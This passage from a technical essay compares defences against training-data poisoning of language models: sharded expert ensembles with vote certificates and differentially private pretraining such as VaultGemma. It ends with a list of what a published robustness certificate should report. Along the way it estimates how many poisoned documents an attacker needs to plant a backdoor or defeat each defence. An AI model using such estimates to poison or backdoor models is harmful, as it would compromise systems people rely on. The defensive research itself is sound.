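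If corrupting an expert takes about 250 documents, an attacker who can choose the shards would need 1,250 to control five of the nine voters. With a secret hash key, the attacker would need roughly 2,250, enough to put about 250 in every shard of the domain. Both numbers are far below the 62,750 for 501 experts. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured, getting 1,250 documents into the data would take about 32,000 successful comments. A radius of four documents therefore offers little protection on the open web, but a radius of four sources could be useful if the sources were publishers or hospitals under contract.

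Design C also compares poorly on data per expert with nine ordinary hashed shards. These would have the same maximum radius and the same number of passes, but each expert would train on 1.67 trillion tokens. The scaling law predicts that their perplexity would be 4% higher than the single model's, compared with 24% higher for experts trained on 52 billion tokens. Specialisation would have to make up the difference, which it might do in some domains because each expert trains only on relevant text.

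| | Design A | Design B, with 100 billion trusted tokens | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 501 | 501 | 288 |
| Tokens per expert | 30 billion | 30 billion, after a seed trained on 100 billion | 52 billion |
| Share of the corpus covered | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Best possible radius in documents | 250 | 250, outside the seed's data | 4 in the prompt's domain |
| Best possible radius in sources, if hashed by source | 250 | 250, outside the seed's data | 4 |
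| Training computation, relative to one model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes per token | 501 | 501 | 9, plus the classifier |
| Result that would refute the design | The right answer seldom has a large enough lead | The seed alone is as accurate as the ensemble | Nine ordinary hashed experts do as well |

### Pretraining with differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a guarantee without dividing the data. The developer trains one network on everything, but caps how much each example can contribute to a training step and adds random noise. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters that was pretrained this way on a corpus of 13 trillion tokens.

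VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its ε is at most 2, so one poisoned sequence can make an outcome, such as a particular backdoor, up to about 7.4 times as likely. The guarantee also allows an extra probability, δ, of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

As with a differentially private seed, the limit grows exponentially with the amount of poison. By the general formula given by Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, k poisoned sequences can raise an outcome's probability from p to at most

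e^(kε) × p + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The table applies this formula to VaultGemma, for an outcome that would have a one-in-a-million chance with clean data.

| Poisoned sequences | First term multiplies the chance by | Second term adds | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 55 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005% |
| 4 | 2,981 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.3% |
| 6 | 162,755 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 16% |
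| 7 | 1.2 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | No limit |
| 13 | 196 billion | More than 1 | No limit |

At 13 sequences, the second term alone exceeds 1, so the formula does not rule out any outcome, even one that clean training could never produce.

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill about 410 sequences. Keeping the multiplier for 410 sequences to e (about 2.7) would require an ε of about 0.0024, roughly 1/820 of VaultGemma's. Repetition would increase the number of affected sequences, because VaultGemma's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times and each copy counts separately under the guarantee. A document of 1,680 tokens spans at least two sequences, so seven copies would affect at least 14.

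The general formula is pessimistic, however, because it does not account for how the training works. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) shows how to calculate the guarantee for a group of examples directly. The method accounts for each poisoned example entering a training step only by chance, so that the whole group rarely appears together. For VaultGemma, a given sequence has about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in a given step. A direct calculation might therefore give a much better result than the table, but none is known for this model. The number of tolerable sequences would have to rise from six to about 410 to cover the 250-document attack.

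Xie and colleagues also derive a certificate for individual answers. Let F_A be the average probability of the leading answer over all the models that the random training process could produce, and F_B the average for the runner-up. The leading answer stays ahead as long as the number of poisoned units is less than

K = (1 / 2ε) × ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

The argument was developed for federated learning, but it depends only on ε and δ. With VaultGemma's values, K is 6.2 if every possible model is certain of the same answer, so the certificate covers six sequences. If the averages are 90% and 10%, K is 0.55 and the certificate covers no sequences.

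A developer who trains only one model can't measure these averages, and the model they release may not give the average answer. A vote certificate instead applies to the ensemble's actual answer. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) similarly notes that differential privacy protects an overall measure such as accuracy, while Deep Partition Aggregation protects each prediction.

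Training with differential privacy also makes a model much worse. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B, a similarly sized model trained without differential privacy, scored 39.8. Sinha and colleagues say that VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that VaultGemma also stated a larger share of inaccurate facts than any of the non-private Gemma models tested. Its average factual score on material from Wikipedia was 22.0, compared with 26.6 to 29.3 for the others. Adding more noise would strengthen the guarantee, but Xie and colleagues found that very strong privacy can reduce the number of certified answers by making the model less accurate.

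VaultGemma also took a lot of compute to train, processing about 53 trillion tokens in four passes through its corpus. But in use it needs only one forward pass per token, and its guarantee applies to every prompt and every kind of misbehaviour at once. Differential privacy may therefore suit an operator worried about a few poisoned sequences, but only Design A could in principle certify answers against 250 poisoned documents anywhere in the corpus.

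### What a published certificate should report

A radius means little without the conditions behind it. A developer who publishes a certificate should report at least the following:

- The unit of poison and the rule that assigns it to a shard. Readers need to know whether a radius of 10 means ten pages or ten websites, and whether rewriting a page counts as one change or two.
- Everything the certificate takes on trust, including the tokenizer, filters, seed, domain classifier and instruction data, and who vouches for each. The developer should also say how much of each expert's training the certificate covers, since Design B could truthfully claim 99.3% of the corpus.
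- The full distribution of radii. In the chat experiments by Ghitu and Wicker, a plain vote by Gemma2-2B experts certified the first token against one change on 86.3% of prompts, but against nine changes on only 9.6%. For longer answers, the developer should also report how many tokens are certified.
- Accuracy at each radius, meaning the share of test questions whose answers are both correct and certified against that many changes. Separate figures for the two are not enough.
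- The accuracy of a single model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. If the experts share a seed, its accuracy when used alone is just as important.
- The cost of training and use, including total computation per token as well as latency. Wang and Feizi give both training and inference times for their ensembles and for a single model, which makes the price of the defence easy to see.

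The developer could also publish the code, the hash key and the contents of a few shards that an outsider picks at random. The outsider could then retrain an expert on one of those shards, which in Design A would take about 0.2% of the computing needed for the full set. If the training is repeatable, the outsider could check that the new expert casts the same votes as the original.
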